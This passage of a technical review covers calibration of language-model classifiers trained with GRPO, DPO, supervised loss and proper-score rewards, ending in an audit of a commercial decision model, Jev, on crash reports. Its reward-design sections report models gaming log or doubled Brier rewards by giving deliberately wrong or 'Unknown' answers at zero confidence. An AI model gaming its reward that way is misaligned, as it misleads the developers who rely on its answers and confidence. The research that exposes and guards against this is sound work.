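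q × (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5) + (1 − q) × (0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × 0.5) = (q + 0.8)/2

The push on the log odds is this target minus q, or (0.8 − q)/2. That is half the push from cross-entropy on the true label, and it is zero only when q is 0.8. With more than two labels, the push reaches zero at a value of q below the true rate. For five labels, that value would be about 0.54 instead of 0.80 if the other four were equally likely.

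The trained models fell well short of that point. On OpenAI's moderation data, the new loss cut ECE from 12.20% to 8.67% for the smallest model, from 11.00% to 7.11% for the middle one, and from 10.68% to 7.11% for the largest. Accuracy stayed within a percentage point of ordinary GRPO's. Mean confidence, estimated as before, was still 96% to 97%, possibly because the new loss had a small weight.

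In all 12 rows, the modified loss had a lower ECE than ordinary GRPO, and in three its ECE was also lower than SFT's. On OpenBookQA, the largest model reached 95.59% accuracy with an ECE of 1.83%, both better than SFT's. Results were less favourable on CommonsenseQA, where the 4-billion-parameter model lost nearly all of GRPO's accuracy gain over SFT and its ECE of 12.91% was still above SFT's 8.81%.

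Applying isotonic regression after ordinary training also gives much of the improvement on familiar data. After isotonic regression, the modified models had an ECE of 2.8% to 3.8% on OpenAI's moderation data, against 4.1% to 4.9% for ordinary GRPO. The modified loss helped the two smaller models much more on XSTest, which the regression had not been fitted to. The middle-sized model had an ECE of 3.9% there, against 11.0% for ordinary GRPO.

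### Did GRPO create the overconfidence?

Yaldiz and colleagues say that GRPO "produces extremely overconfident models", but their table supports a narrower claim, that GRPO failed to repair existing overconfidence. Their "base" models were Qwen3 models that had already been through post-training, including reinforcement learning, and their confidence was close to 100% on everything before the experiment. The researchers argue that a calibrated model would also become overconfident, for the reasons given in the previous section, but they did not test this.

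The cause of SFT's advantage is also unclear, because only the GRPO models reasoned before answering. An SFT model trained to reason might have been just as certain as the GRPO models.

Xie and colleagues' experiment with Qwen3-4B-Instruct provides a partial check. Four of the seven tasks had fixed labels, and the confidence score came directly from the label probabilities. The cells again give accuracy and ECE in per cent.

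| Task | Starting model | SFT | GRPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no reading questions (BoolQ) | 84.4 / 14.9 | 89.3 / 1.3 | 87.7 / 12.0 | 89.2 / 10.5 |
| CommonsenseQA | 78.2 / 19.6 | 83.5 / 1.4 | 80.2 / 18.9 | 81.8 / 17.2 |
| News topics (AG News) | 85.6 / 13.2 | 90.4 / 2.2 | 88.8 / 10.8 | 89.5 / 10.1 |
| Sentence completion (HellaSwag) | 79.6 / 18.2 | 91.3 / 4.0 | 85.4 / 13.7 | 89.4 / 10.0 |

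The pattern is the same as in the Amazon moderation results. GRPO and the starting model both had an ECE close to their error rate on every task, while SFT removed most of the calibration error. Reasoning therefore probably does not explain the whole gap between SFT and GRPO. SFT was also more accurate here, so the trade-off between accuracy and calibration that Yaldiz and colleagues describe does not always occur.

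The paper's results only partly support the claim in its abstract that GRPO and DPO "degraded confidence reliability". Average ECE, where lower is better, fell under both methods. The average AUC for separating right answers from wrong ones fell only after DPO. It was 0.806 at the start, 0.809 after GRPO, 0.785 after DPO and 0.879 after SFT.

Xie and colleagues also show how such extreme scores affect a practical task, in which the model looked up documents for a trivia question whenever its confidence was below a threshold. With the starting model, raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the share of questions it looked up from 25% to only 31%, because few scores lay between those values. With the SFT model, the share rose from 2% to 84%, so an operator could use the threshold to control how often the model searched.

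Other experiments do show confidence rising under GRPO. Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems with its thinking mode off, then gave it eight attempts at each problem on a competition exam. Mean confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. To keep better accuracy from masking the effect, they counted only the bins where confidence exceeded accuracy. This overconfidence error rose from 0.312 to 0.362, even though the model solved more problems.

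This result is the clearest sign that correctness rewards can add overconfidence, but it is hard to apply to classification. Ma and colleagues define token-based confidence as the product of the probabilities of all the tokens in a response. For a 1,000-token solution, a product of 0.88 would require an average token probability of about 0.9999. The plotted value is therefore more likely to be a per-token average or a stated confidence, and there is no reason to expect a per-token average to match the share of correct answers.

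### Effects on ranking

Overconfidence is less serious if the scores still rank right answers above wrong ones, because recalibration can then correct them. *Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reports that GRPO also damaged this ranking in mathematics. AUC, which measures the ranking, steadily worsened as accuracy improved in Qwen2.5-Math models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. These started as base models with no previous reinforcement learning, so earlier post-training can't explain the decline.

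*Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with GRPO and compared the probabilities the model assigned to its own right and wrong responses. Both rose, and the average gap between them shrank. The paper calls this miscalibration, but a smaller gap can be harmless if the ranking stays the same. For example, if every right response moves from 0.90 to 0.99 and every wrong one from 0.60 to 0.95, the gap shrinks from 0.30 to 0.04, but every right response still ranks above every wrong one.

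Xie and colleagues found almost no change in ranking after GRPO, but their model had already been through GRPO, so most of any loss may have happened earlier. Their tasks also included short labels, where a single token gives the whole answer. The Qwen2.5-Math study scored long solutions, whose probabilities depend on wording as well as correctness. Neither result settles whether GRPO would harm the ranking of a moderation classifier that started from a base model.

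### Larger models and exceptions

Somewhat larger open models show the same overconfidence. Xie and colleagues tested the released version of Qwen3-30B, which had an error rate of 10.9% and an ECE of 10.0% on the reading questions. Its average ECE over the seven tasks was 11.6%, compared with 16.3% for the 4-billion-parameter version, but its accuracy was also 7 percentage points higher. In the study by Luo, Wang and colleagues, Gemma-3-27B had an ECE of 23.8%, the highest of the three models in their main results. These figures show that large post-trained models can be badly calibrated, but not which training stage was responsible, because none of them comes from comparing checkpoints before and after reinforcement learning.

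GLM-4-9B is an exception, with an ECE between 1.6% and 3.7% on three of the four label tasks and 8.6% on the fourth. Its accuracy was similar to that of the other models. Xie and colleagues say that nearly all modern language models end their training with reinforcement learning. If GLM-4-9B did too, its label probabilities stayed close to calibrated through that training. Its judgements of its own free-form answers were much less well calibrated, with an ECE of 31.5% on trivia questions.

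Llama-3.1-8B is a less certain exception. Xiao and colleagues called its calibration decent, while Luo, Wang and colleagues measured an ECE of 10.8% for the instruction-tuned version. The two groups may have tested different versions or used different questions. The two findings may also be consistent, since 10.8% is smaller than any of the four errors that Xiao and colleagues tried to correct.

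## Rewarding the probability itself

A correctness reward is the same for a right answer whether the model was sure or guessing. The alternative is to have the model give a probability and reward it with a proper scoring rule. Because rewards should be higher for better forecasts, scores in this section have the opposite sign from the penalties used earlier. For the earlier group of messages, of which 70% break a rule, the expected log score is −0.61 for a report of 0.70 and −1.39 for a report of 0.99. The expected Brier scores are −0.21 and −0.29. The calibrated report scores higher under both scoring rules, whereas a correctness reward favours 0.99.

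### When this is ordinary supervised training

If the probability is a direct output of the network, read from the label tokens or a classification head, the expected log score is the cross-entropy loss with its sign changed. Maximising the score therefore minimises the loss, and a developer who rewards the log score on labelled messages is doing supervised training. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) trains its classifier directly on a scoring rule because sampling would add noise without changing the optimum. It also notes that TypeSafe, the maker of Jev, calls its own objective "reinforcement learning for calibrated decisions" but has not published the details.

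Reinforcement learning can reach this optimum too, if the reward is right. *SanSi* (2026) samples an answer a with probability p_a and pays c_a − p_a, where c_a is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Writing ∇ for the gradient with respect to the model's weights, the average update is

Σ p_a (c_a − p_a) ∇log p_a = Σ (c_a − p_a) ∇p_a = −½ ∇ Σ (p_a − c_a)²

The last expression is half the gradient of the Brier score, summed over the labels. Over three training runs, this reward gave an average ECE of 0.076, against 0.093 for a supervised loss, and its ECE was lower in every run. Accuracy with this reward ranged from 0.9 points below to 0.3 points above that of the supervised loss. Three runs are too few to show that reinforcement learning calibrates better, but they suggest that sampling answers does not harm calibration when the reward is based on a proper score.

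Rewarding the sampled label with its own Brier score fails. Suppose a message breaks a rule and the model gives the label "breaks a rule" a probability of 0.9. If the model samples that label, the reward is −(0.9 − 1)² = −0.01. If it samples "allowed", which is wrong and had a probability of 0.1, the reward is −(0.1 − 0)² = −0.01. The rewards are equal, so an algorithm that compares samples learns nothing from them. The useful signal is how the reward changes with the weights, which a policy gradient omits if it treats the reward as a fixed number. *Learning a calibrated decision head from logged bandit feedback* (2026) derives this omission for both the Brier and log scores. It also cites a test on CLINC150, a set of user requests sorted by intent, in which reinforcement learning with a proper score never beat cross-entropy (94.6 against 96.3).

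### When reinforcement learning is needed

Cross-entropy requires the correct label, but a company that routes each complaint to one of ten teams may learn only whether it chose the right team. If it chose the wrong one, it still does not know the correct label. *Narrow Decision Models* recommends reinforcement learning for such cases.

More commonly, the model produces the probability by generating text. If it writes "0.9", the tokens in that number were sampled at random, so the number has no derivative with respect to the weights. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* explains that training can then use only the score each sampled number received, and make the better-scoring numbers more likely.

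Cross-entropy has the same problem with reasoning. It can train the decision token after a finished trace, but it can't compare the traces the model might have written. *StartLux-Decision* (2026) therefore uses a frozen scorer to read a probability for each option after the reasoning, then rewards the reasoning with a proper score of those probabilities.

### How GRPO can undo a proper score

Even a proper reward can fail to produce calibrated probabilities if the algorithm distorts it. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) trained models to state the probability of a yes/no outcome and rewarded them with the log score. They compared GRPO with three alternatives: GRPO without the division by the group's standard deviation, PPO, and RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out), which compares each sample's reward with the mean reward of the others.

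The paper's first experiment used 10,000 made-up questions in 20 categories. Each category had its own rate of "yes" answers, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. A simple table stood in for the language model and chose one of 99 probabilities, from 0.01 to 0.99, for each category.

In the second experiment, Qwen3-4B predicted the results of a real biological screen in which researchers used CRISPR, a gene-editing technique, to turn down about 2,000 genes in human cells. Given a gene and a pattern of gene activity, the model had to reason and then state the chance that turning down the gene would strongly affect the pattern. Half the cases were positive, and the test genes did not appear in training.

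| Algorithm | ECE, synthetic | ECE, CRISPR | AUC, synthetic | AUC, CRISPR | Accuracy, synthetic | Accuracy, CRISPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.292 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 0.036 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.040 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.038 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

On the synthetic questions, training with standard GRPO pushed the stated probabilities to 0.99 for every category with a rate above one half and to 0.01 for every category with a rate below it. A correctness reward would have had the same result. The ECE is consistent with this, since the likelier answer is right 75% of the time on average, which is 0.24 below 0.99. Recalibration can't fix the lower AUC, because categories with rates of 0.55 and 0.95 now have the same score.

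The CRISPR result for standard GRPO comes from a checkpoint taken long after its reward on validation data had begun to fall. Bereket and Leskovec chose the other three checkpoints by their validation reward, but took GRPO's from the same step to see where it converges. A developer who stopped training GRPO sooner would probably have got a better calibrated model.

### Why dividing by the standard deviation causes overconfidence

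GRPO samples several responses to a question, and in this task all of them face the same outcome. Suppose the true chance of "yes" is 0.7, and half of the samples state 0.70 while the other half state 0.90. If the answer is yes, 0.90 scores better, by log 0.9 − log 0.7 = 0.25. If the answer is no, it scores worse, by log 0.3 − log 0.1 = 1.10. Measured from the group mean, 0.90 therefore earns +0.126 or −0.549, and its average advantage is

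0.7 × 0.126 − 0.3 × 0.549 = −0.08

Training makes 0.90 less likely, as it should. But the group's standard deviation is also 0.126 when the answer is yes and 0.549 when it is no. Dividing by it turns the two advantages into +1 and −1, and the average becomes

0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 1 = +0.4

Training now makes 0.90 more likely. The large penalty for a confident mistake had discouraged it, but the division shrinks that penalty to the size of the small gain from a confident success.

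The same thing happens whenever the sampled numbers lie close together. Let them have a mean of q and a standard deviation of s, and let p be the true chance of "yes". The slope of the log score is 1/q after a yes and −1/(1 − q) after a no, so the rewards have standard deviations of about s/q and s/(1 − q). The average push on the stated number is

without the division: p/q − (1 − p)/(1 − q)

with the division: (2p − 1)/s

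Without the division, the push is zero only at q = p, but with it the push is upward whenever p is above 0.5, however high q already is. The factor 2p − 1 is also the slope of the expected correctness reward, so both lead to certainty.

The slopes of the Brier score cancel in the same way. Bereket and Leskovec calculated the advantages for that score and found a similar bias, though they trained models only with the log score. They also found that the bias is small while the model's probabilities are widely spread and grows as they concentrate, so overconfidence leads to more overconfidence. Limiting the size of each update, which both GRPO and PPO do, had no noticeable effect on calibration.

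Dividing by a standard deviation taken over a whole batch of questions avoids this bias because it treats both outcomes alike, but it can still change how much each term contributes to training. *From Retrieval to Typed Decisions* (2026) analyses a recipe that combines cross-entropy with a reward term estimated by adding random noise to the logits. The noise shrinks from 0.4 to 0.1 during training, and the differences in reward shrink with it. Dividing by their standard deviation therefore makes the reward term grow roughly fourfold, until it dominates the cross-entropy term.

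### Adding a Brier term to the correctness reward

When a model chooses an answer and also states its confidence in it, a proper score alone gives it a way to cheat. It can answer wrongly on purpose, state 0%, and earn a perfect score. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, prevent this by adding the Brier score to the correctness reward. With c = 1 for a right answer, c = 0 for a wrong one, and q for the stated confidence:

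reward = c − (q − c)²

If the answer is right with probability p, the expected Brier penalty is smallest when the stated confidence q equals p, where it is p(1 − p). The highest expected reward is then p − p(1 − p) = p². This increases with p, so the model maximizes its expected reward by giving the answer most likely to be right and setting q = p.

A log term doesn't have this property. The best expected reward becomes

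p + p log p + (1 − p) log(1 − p)

An answer that is certain to be wrong, given with 0% confidence, receives a reward of 0, while an answer with an even chance of being right has an expected reward of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19. Trying to answer correctly has a higher expected reward than giving a deliberately wrong answer only when the chance of being right, p, is above about 0.65.

A two-label classifier is less vulnerable to this. Its labels have probabilities p and 1 − p, so the log terms are the same for both, and the likelier label always gets the higher reward. To exploit the reward, the model would need a response outside the label set, such as "unknown", or a message on which it was already certain. A classifier with many labels usually has at least one that is almost surely wrong.

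The reward trains the model to state calibrated confidence, but it does not calibrate the token probabilities. Since p² is largest for the most likely answer, training still favours giving that answer every time. The label-token probability and vote frequency may therefore still be close to 1, so anyone who uses such a model as a classifier should use its stated confidence instead.

Damani and colleagues trained the Qwen2.5-7B base model on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so the model often lacked evidence. They used GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation. The table shows results on HotpotQA questions with all the evidence, and averages over six other datasets.

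| Training | HotpotQA: accuracy | AUC | ECE | Other data: accuracy | AUC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Correctness reward | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Correctness reward, plus a supervised confidence classifier | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| Correctness and Brier reward | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.21 |

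The model trained on correctness alone had an expected calibration error (ECE) equal to its error rate, so it stated almost full confidence throughout. Adding the Brier term to the reward removed nearly all of the calibration error on HotpotQA and lowered accuracy by about one point. On unfamiliar datasets, ECE fell to 0.21, which is still large.

The stronger baseline is a supervised classifier, a second 7-billion-parameter model trained with cross-entropy to predict whether the first model's answers are right. It came close to the Brier reward on HotpotQA. After training on mathematics instead, both methods had an ECE of 0.10, but the classifier was much better at ranking right answers above wrong ones (AUC 0.78, against 0.67). The Brier reward did better on unfamiliar data in both experiments, and it needs only one model.

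Most of the improvement came from the Brier reward, although the model trained with it also wrote an analysis of its own uncertainty before stating a number. Telling that model to skip the analysis raised its ECE on HotpotQA only from 0.03 to 0.09. Giving the correctness-trained model the same analysis prompt lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34.

Results varied with the starting model. Adding the Brier term to the correctness reward lowered ECE on HotpotQA from 0.38 to 0.09 for OLMo-2-7B-Instruct, but only from 0.36 to 0.23 for Qwen3-8B. Earlier post-training alone doesn't explain why Qwen3 remained so overconfident, because both models had been through it.

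### Training confidence with the answers held fixed

Separating the answer from the confidence removes the incentive to game the reward. In *Rewarding Doubt*, Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025) had a model answer trivia questions and then state its confidence as a whole number from 0 to 10. They treated each answer as fixed and used PPO to train only the stated confidence. The reward was the log score, clipped to keep the penalty for a confident mistake finite.

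For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, ECE fell from 0.346 to 0.023, and accuracy stayed at 63%. The paper also reports results for a supervised probe, a small classifier trained to predict from the model's internal activations whether an answer is right. The table compares the two methods on five models.

| Model | ECE before | ECE, log-score reward | ECE, supervised probe | AUC, reward | AUC, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
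| Llama-3-8B | 0.346 | 0.023 | 0.019 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.277 | 0.026 | 0.015 | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.533 | 0.148 | 0.019 | 0.91 | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.362 | 0.130 | 0.099 | 0.89 | 0.87 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.321 | 0.092 | 0.030 | 0.86 | 0.87 |

The probe had lower ECE on every model, but the reward-trained confidence usually ranked answers better. The two methods scored different sets of answers. Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy was 42% in the reward experiment and 25% in the probe experiment, so the columns can be compared only roughly.

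Cross-entropy can train a model's confidence from a record of which answers were right, just as a moderation classifier learns from labels of 0 and 1. Bani-Harouni and colleagues use the same record to compute their reward. They argue that supervised training would need an artificial target because nobody can observe the true probability that an answer is right, but cross-entropy doesn't require that probability. With the answers fixed, the main reason to use reinforcement learning is that the model writes its confidence as text.

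The calibration gains from training carried over to some new subjects but not others. On medical exam questions, ECE fell from 0.448 to 0.115, compared with 0.210 for the probe. On commonsense questions, ECE was 0.282 before training and 0.293 after, although AUC rose from 0.54 to 0.64.

Damani and colleagues tested a similar design. When they used only a Brier reward and applied it to whole responses, the model soon gave empty or trivial answers with zero confidence, and its accuracy fell to 0. Applying the reward only to the analysis and the stated confidence kept accuracy at 62% and gave an ECE of 0.08, but the AUC was just 0.53.

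### Which rewards a model can game

In July 2026, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, worked out in general when answering wrongly pays. A model that states confidence c earns f(c) if its answer is right and g(c) if it is wrong. Honesty is the best policy if the two slopes balance at c = p:

p f′(p) + (1 − p) g′(p) = 0

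The honest model's expected reward is p f(p) + (1 − p) g(p). The slope terms cancel, so its derivative with respect to p is f(p) − g(p). A more likely answer therefore never has a lower expected reward, as long as a right answer gets at least as much reward as a wrong one at every confidence. In a sensible scheme, f rises with confidence and g falls, so the developer only needs to check this condition at the lowest confidence.

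The problem with the log term is that a right answer stated near 0% earns a hugely negative reward, while a wrong one earns about 0. An infinite penalty for a wrong answer stated at 100% is harmless. For example, f(c) = c for right answers and g(c) = c + log(1 − c) for wrong ones include that penalty, but both functions start at 0 and a likelier answer always earns a higher expected reward. A bounded reward can still be open to gaming. If the Brier term counts double, the best expected reward is p(2p − 1), which is negative for p between 0 and 0.5, so the model would do better to give a deliberately wrong answer at 0% and earn 0.

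Tan and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with each reward. The table shows percentage accuracy on HotpotQA questions from which they had randomly removed two sources, and on the medium-difficulty problems in DeepMath, a mathematics dataset.

| Reward | HotpotQA, easy | Medium | Hard | DeepMath, medium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7 | 42.5 | 21.0 | 39.4 |
| Correctness and Brier | 63.2 | 41.8 | 20.3 | 38.0 |
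| Correctness and double Brier | 53.0 | 23.2 | 9.6 | 0.0 |
| Correctness and log | 20.2 | 6.2 | 2.0 | 0.0 |

As the theory predicts, the double Brier term caused the largest relative loss of accuracy on hard questions, where accuracy fell by more than half, compared with about a sixth on easy ones. Some of the models gave answers such as "Unknown" with zero confidence. On ordinary HotpotQA questions, however, even the log term lowered accuracy by only about one point.

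This helps explain why two of Damani and colleagues' results differ. A log term made their model abandon a toy task, which was to guess the next draw from an unknown distribution. On HotpotQA, the log-trained model kept an accuracy of 59.5%, and they saw no sign of gaming. Their HotpotQA test used questions with all the evidence present, so it would miss some gaming on harder questions. But accuracy also held up on the six other datasets, so the larger model or other details of training probably mattered too.

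Shrinking the log term to about a fifth of its original size prevented the problem in Tan and colleagues' experiments. At that weight, cheating increases the reward only on answers with less than about a 1.3% chance of being right.

A safe reward can still train a model poorly. The reward with f(c) = c reached only 22.6% accuracy on the medium DeepMath problems, although nothing in it rewards wrong answers. It penalises overconfidence more heavily than underconfidence, and among the safe rewards tested, those with this asymmetry generally produced less confident models. All the models had roughly 2 to 4 billion parameters, so the accuracy losses may not occur in large models.

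### Too few numbers

A model can learn only from the confidence values it states during training. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) finds that models initially favour a few high values and rarely sample low ones. Calibration rewards lowered ECE by shifting probability among these high values until average confidence roughly matched accuracy, but they did not improve AUC. *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise reports that models trained on mathematics with Damani and colleagues' reward stayed overconfident overall and almost never stated very low confidence.

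In Damani and colleagues' own HotpotQA experiment, the model used the whole range of probabilities and AUC rose clearly. One likely reason is that missing paragraphs are easier to notice than a flaw in a mathematical argument.

Sampling a number also adds to the expected error. If the true chance is 0.70 and the model states 0.60 half the time and 0.80 the other half, its expected Brier score is 0.01 worse than if it always stated 0.70. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* shows that this added error equals the variance of the stated number. It proposes reading the confidence from the relative probability of two reserved tokens and training that probability directly with squared error, while reinforcement learning still trains the answer. It reports better accuracy and calibration on both mathematics and code than methods that reward a written number.

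In *Shared Experience, Separate Learning*, Ni, Bi and colleagues (2026) train separate parameters for confidence on the same responses used to train the answering model. On Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, this produced better confidence estimates than training answering and confidence together with reinforcement learning.

Ma and colleagues justify such separation by arguing that the gradients for accuracy and calibration conflict when one objective combines them. This is compatible with Damani and colleagues' proof, since two goals can share an optimum and still have conflicting gradients during training. But Ma and colleagues' own confidence reward is not a proper score, as Tan and colleagues point out. It is the negative absolute distance between the stated confidence and a weighted average of the answer's own correctness and the accuracy of the sampled group. Suppose the two weights are equal,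 the group is right 70% of the time, and the model can't tell which of its answers are right. The target is then 0.85 for right answers and 0.35 for wrong ones, and the model maximizes its expected reward by always stating the more common target, 0.85, even though only 70% of its answers are right.

### What trained confidence tracks

A proper score rewards the best estimate a model can make, but it can't supply information the model lacks. In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (September 2026) examined what models learn when they are trained to predict their own accuracy. They used ten open models and three sets of multiple-choice questions, on science, medicine and arithmetic. Before answering, each model predicted the probability it would give to the correct option. The training was supervised, with a squared-error loss, and the test questions came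 from topics absent from training.

The correlation between the models' confidence and their accuracy rose from 0.04 before training to 0.73 after. Part of this increase may be due to a change in measurement, because confidence was taken from the models' text before training and from a probe afterward.

The researchers then compared the predictions with output consistency, which measures how concentrated a model's probabilities are on one option, right or wrong. On arithmetic, where the test questions closely resembled the training ones, Qwen3.5-9B's predictions correlated at 0.99 with its accuracy and 0.84 with its consistency. On medical questions from new specialties, the correlations were 0.81 with accuracy and 0.94 with consistency. The model gave high confidence on many of the medical questions where it reliably chose the same wrong option. Across all the datasets, the further a question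 was from the training data, the more closely confidence followed consistency instead of accuracy.

This explanation fits the weaker calibration that Damani and colleagues and Bani-Harouni and colleagues found on unfamiliar data. Yax and colleagues did not test reinforcement learning, reasoning or large models, so it remains a conjecture for models trained by reward to report confidence. If it is right for those models, a moderation model trained with a proper score would still let a new coded insult through with high confidence until its training data included labelled examples of similar messages.

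## Jev: a decision model trained for calibration and tested by outsiders

TypeSafe AI released Jev in September 2026 as a commercial model for making decisions inside software. The company says it trained Jev by reinforcement learning to give calibrated probabilities, which makes Jev a good case for testing whether rewarding a model for the probabilities it gives works in a real product. But outsiders can test only the finished model, and its calibration depends heavily on the task.

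### What Jev returns

A request to Jev contains a "state", such as a forum message, and one or more questions about it. TypeSafe AI's *Introduction* to its documentation lists three types of question:

| Type | Task | What Jev returns |
|---|---|---|
| Choice | Pick one option from a list | The option, a probability for every option, and a confidence value |
| Score | Place the state on a scale of described levels | The score, a probability for every level, and a confidence value |
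| Noul | Judge whether a statement is true | One number between 0 and 1 |

Jev writes no text, so it can't return a label that the user didn't offer, but it can choose the wrong one. It answers each question in a request without access to its other answers.

The confidence value is easy to misread, because it is not the probability of the chosen option. Deußer, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev*, take this formula from the documentation, for K options with a highest probability of p:

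confidence value = (K × p − 1) / (K − 1)

The formula gives 0 when all the options are equally likely and 1 when Jev is certain. With two options, a probability of 0.80 becomes a confidence value of 0.60, so a moderator who sends messages to review when the confidence value is below 0.90 is sending every message with a probability below 0.95. Calibration has to be checked on the probabilities, because the confidence value isn't meant to match accuracy.

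### What TypeSafe claims and what it has published

TypeSafe's founder, who previously worked at OpenAI on the methods behind ChatGPT, wrote the launch post, *Introducing System One Models and Jev* (Almeida, 2026). The post contrasts RLHF and RLVR with TypeSafe's "Reinforcement Learning for Calibrated Decisions" (RLCD), whose stated aim is "epistemically honest probabilities".

The post explains "calibrated" as "higher confidence means higher accuracy". That describes ranking, which a badly overconfident model can also do well.

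AI Engineer's *Jev CEO* (2026) summarises a talk before the launch in which Almeida explained some of his reasoning. He argued that reward models can easily detect and penalise visible doubt, which trains language models to sound confident. Leng and colleagues' tests of reward models support this. When someone asked whether TypeSafe's method was a form of RLVR, Almeida said it was not, but he didn't disclose the algorithm.

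*Emo-Jev* (2026) reports that TypeSafe's own evaluations cover security incidents, reviews of AI agents' activity, invoices and customer service. According to *Typed Decision Models*, these evaluations compare Jev's answers with the average answer of two frontier models. They can show that Jev is a cheap substitute for those models, but not that its probabilities match how often its answers are true.

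TypeSafe has not published Jev's architecture, training data or reward, and Rafe and Das found no published calibration figures either. Outside accounts of the training are therefore conjecture, even when they sound definite. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* says that Jev went through encoder pretraining, supervised training of a decision head, and then RLCD. *Bongard* (2026) cites an outsider who inferred from how Jev's interface behaves that the model uses a decoder, the usual design for text-generating models. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, and TypeSafe has confirmed neither.

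The name RLCD doesn't reliably indicate how other developers train their copies. *The Hitchhiker's Guide* presents OpenJev-RLCD as the first open implementation of the method, but says it uses supervised fine-tuning and temperature scaling.

### The audit of Texas crash reports

The most careful test of Jev's calibration is Rafe and Das's study of police crash reports. They gave Jev written descriptions of Texas crashes and asked 27 questions about each. Sixteen of the questions asked whether the report mentioned something, such as a driver falling asleep or a tyre failing. Jev coded 195,857 reports for about $30.

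To check the probabilities, three people with graduate training in transport safety read 400 of the reports. They used the same written criteria as Jev and recorded what each report stated, whether or not it was likely to be true. They couldn't see Jev's answers or each other's. At least two of them made each judgement, and they agreed 99% of the time. After removing 49 judgements that were unclear or disputed, Rafe and Das had 2,416 to compare with Jev's probabilities.

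Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol, two general models, answered the same questions about the same reports and stated a probability for each answer. The results below are weighted to represent all the reports. Precision is the share of flags that are correct.

| Measure | Jev | Claude Fable 5.1 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.902 | 0.959 | 0.970 |
| Recall | 0.915 | 0.976 | 0.814 |
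| F1 | 0.908 | 0.967 | 0.885 |
| ECE | 0.0231 | 0.0282 | 0.0027 |
| Calibration slope | 1.63 | 2.55 | 0.98 |
| Brier score | 0.0045 | 0.0025 | 0.0056 |

GPT-5.6 Sol was calibrated as delivered, while Jev and Fable 5.1 were not. (According to a note under the paper's results, all three failed the calibration test, but this contradicts both the paper's text and Sol's test statistic.) Fable 5.1 had the worst ECE, but it separated true cases from false ones so well that it still had the best Brier score. Sol had the best ECE and the worst Brier score. Sol's F1 score was not distinguishable from Jev's, while Fable 5.1's was clearly higher.

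The ECEs all look small because most of the answers are obvious. On average, only 2.7% of the statements were true, and a typical report doesn't mention pregnancy or tyre failure. An ECE of 0.0231 is large relative to a base rate of 0.027.

There are two reasons for caution about the comparison. Rafe and Das chose reports by Jev's probabilities to get enough cases in the middle of its range, and some judgements carry 189 times the weight of others, so a few heavily weighted cases could move the general models' figures. Dropping the disputed judgements also removed some cases where a middling probability might have been right. Counting all the disputed judgements as mistakes by Jev would lower its F1 to 0.875.

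### Too high on average and also too moderate

Jev's average probability was 4.8%, well above the true rate of 2.7%, but its slope of 1.63 means its probabilities were not extreme enough. These findings seem to conflict because people often use "overconfident" both for probabilities that are too high and for those too close to 0 or 1.

The fitted calibration curve shows how both can be true. With the study's intercept of −0.82, it is

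P(true) = σ(−0.82 + 1.63 × log(p/(1 − p)))

| Jev's probability | Rate implied by the curve |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.4% |
| 0.20 | 4% |
| 0.50 | 31% |
| 0.80 | 81% |
| 0.95 | 98% |

Jev's probabilities are too high below about 0.79 and slightly too low above it, so they should be more extreme at both ends. Their average is too high because nearly all the answers have low probabilities, which Jev overestimates.

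Adding up Jev's probabilities to estimate how many crashes involved a given factor would overcount them by almost 80%, although the error doesn't change how the reports rank.

Correctness rewards should produce the reverse pattern, a slope below 1. Fable 5.1's slope was even higher than Jev's, and nobody has described Fable 5.1 as trained with RLCD, so RLCD may not be the reason for Jev's moderation.

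### The floor at 0.01

Jev rounds its probabilities to two decimal places, which its documentation doesn't mention. In 2.4 million answers to the yes/no questions, Rafe and Das never saw a zero. The lowest value was 0.01, so if a statement is true in fewer than 1% of cases, Jev's average probability is bound to be too high. For a base rate of ρ,

ECE ≥ 0.01 − ρ

About 0.2% of the reports mention a pregnancy, so the ECE on that question can't be below about 0.008. The measured ECE was 0.011, so most of the error comes from the rounding. On a forum where 100 of 100,000 messages contain a threat, the sum of Jev's probabilities would put the number of threats at 1,000 or more, even if Jev recognised all 100.

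Recalibration can map 0.01 to a smaller number and so remove this bias, but it can't separate the cases that share the value.

### Recalibrating Jev on the crash reports

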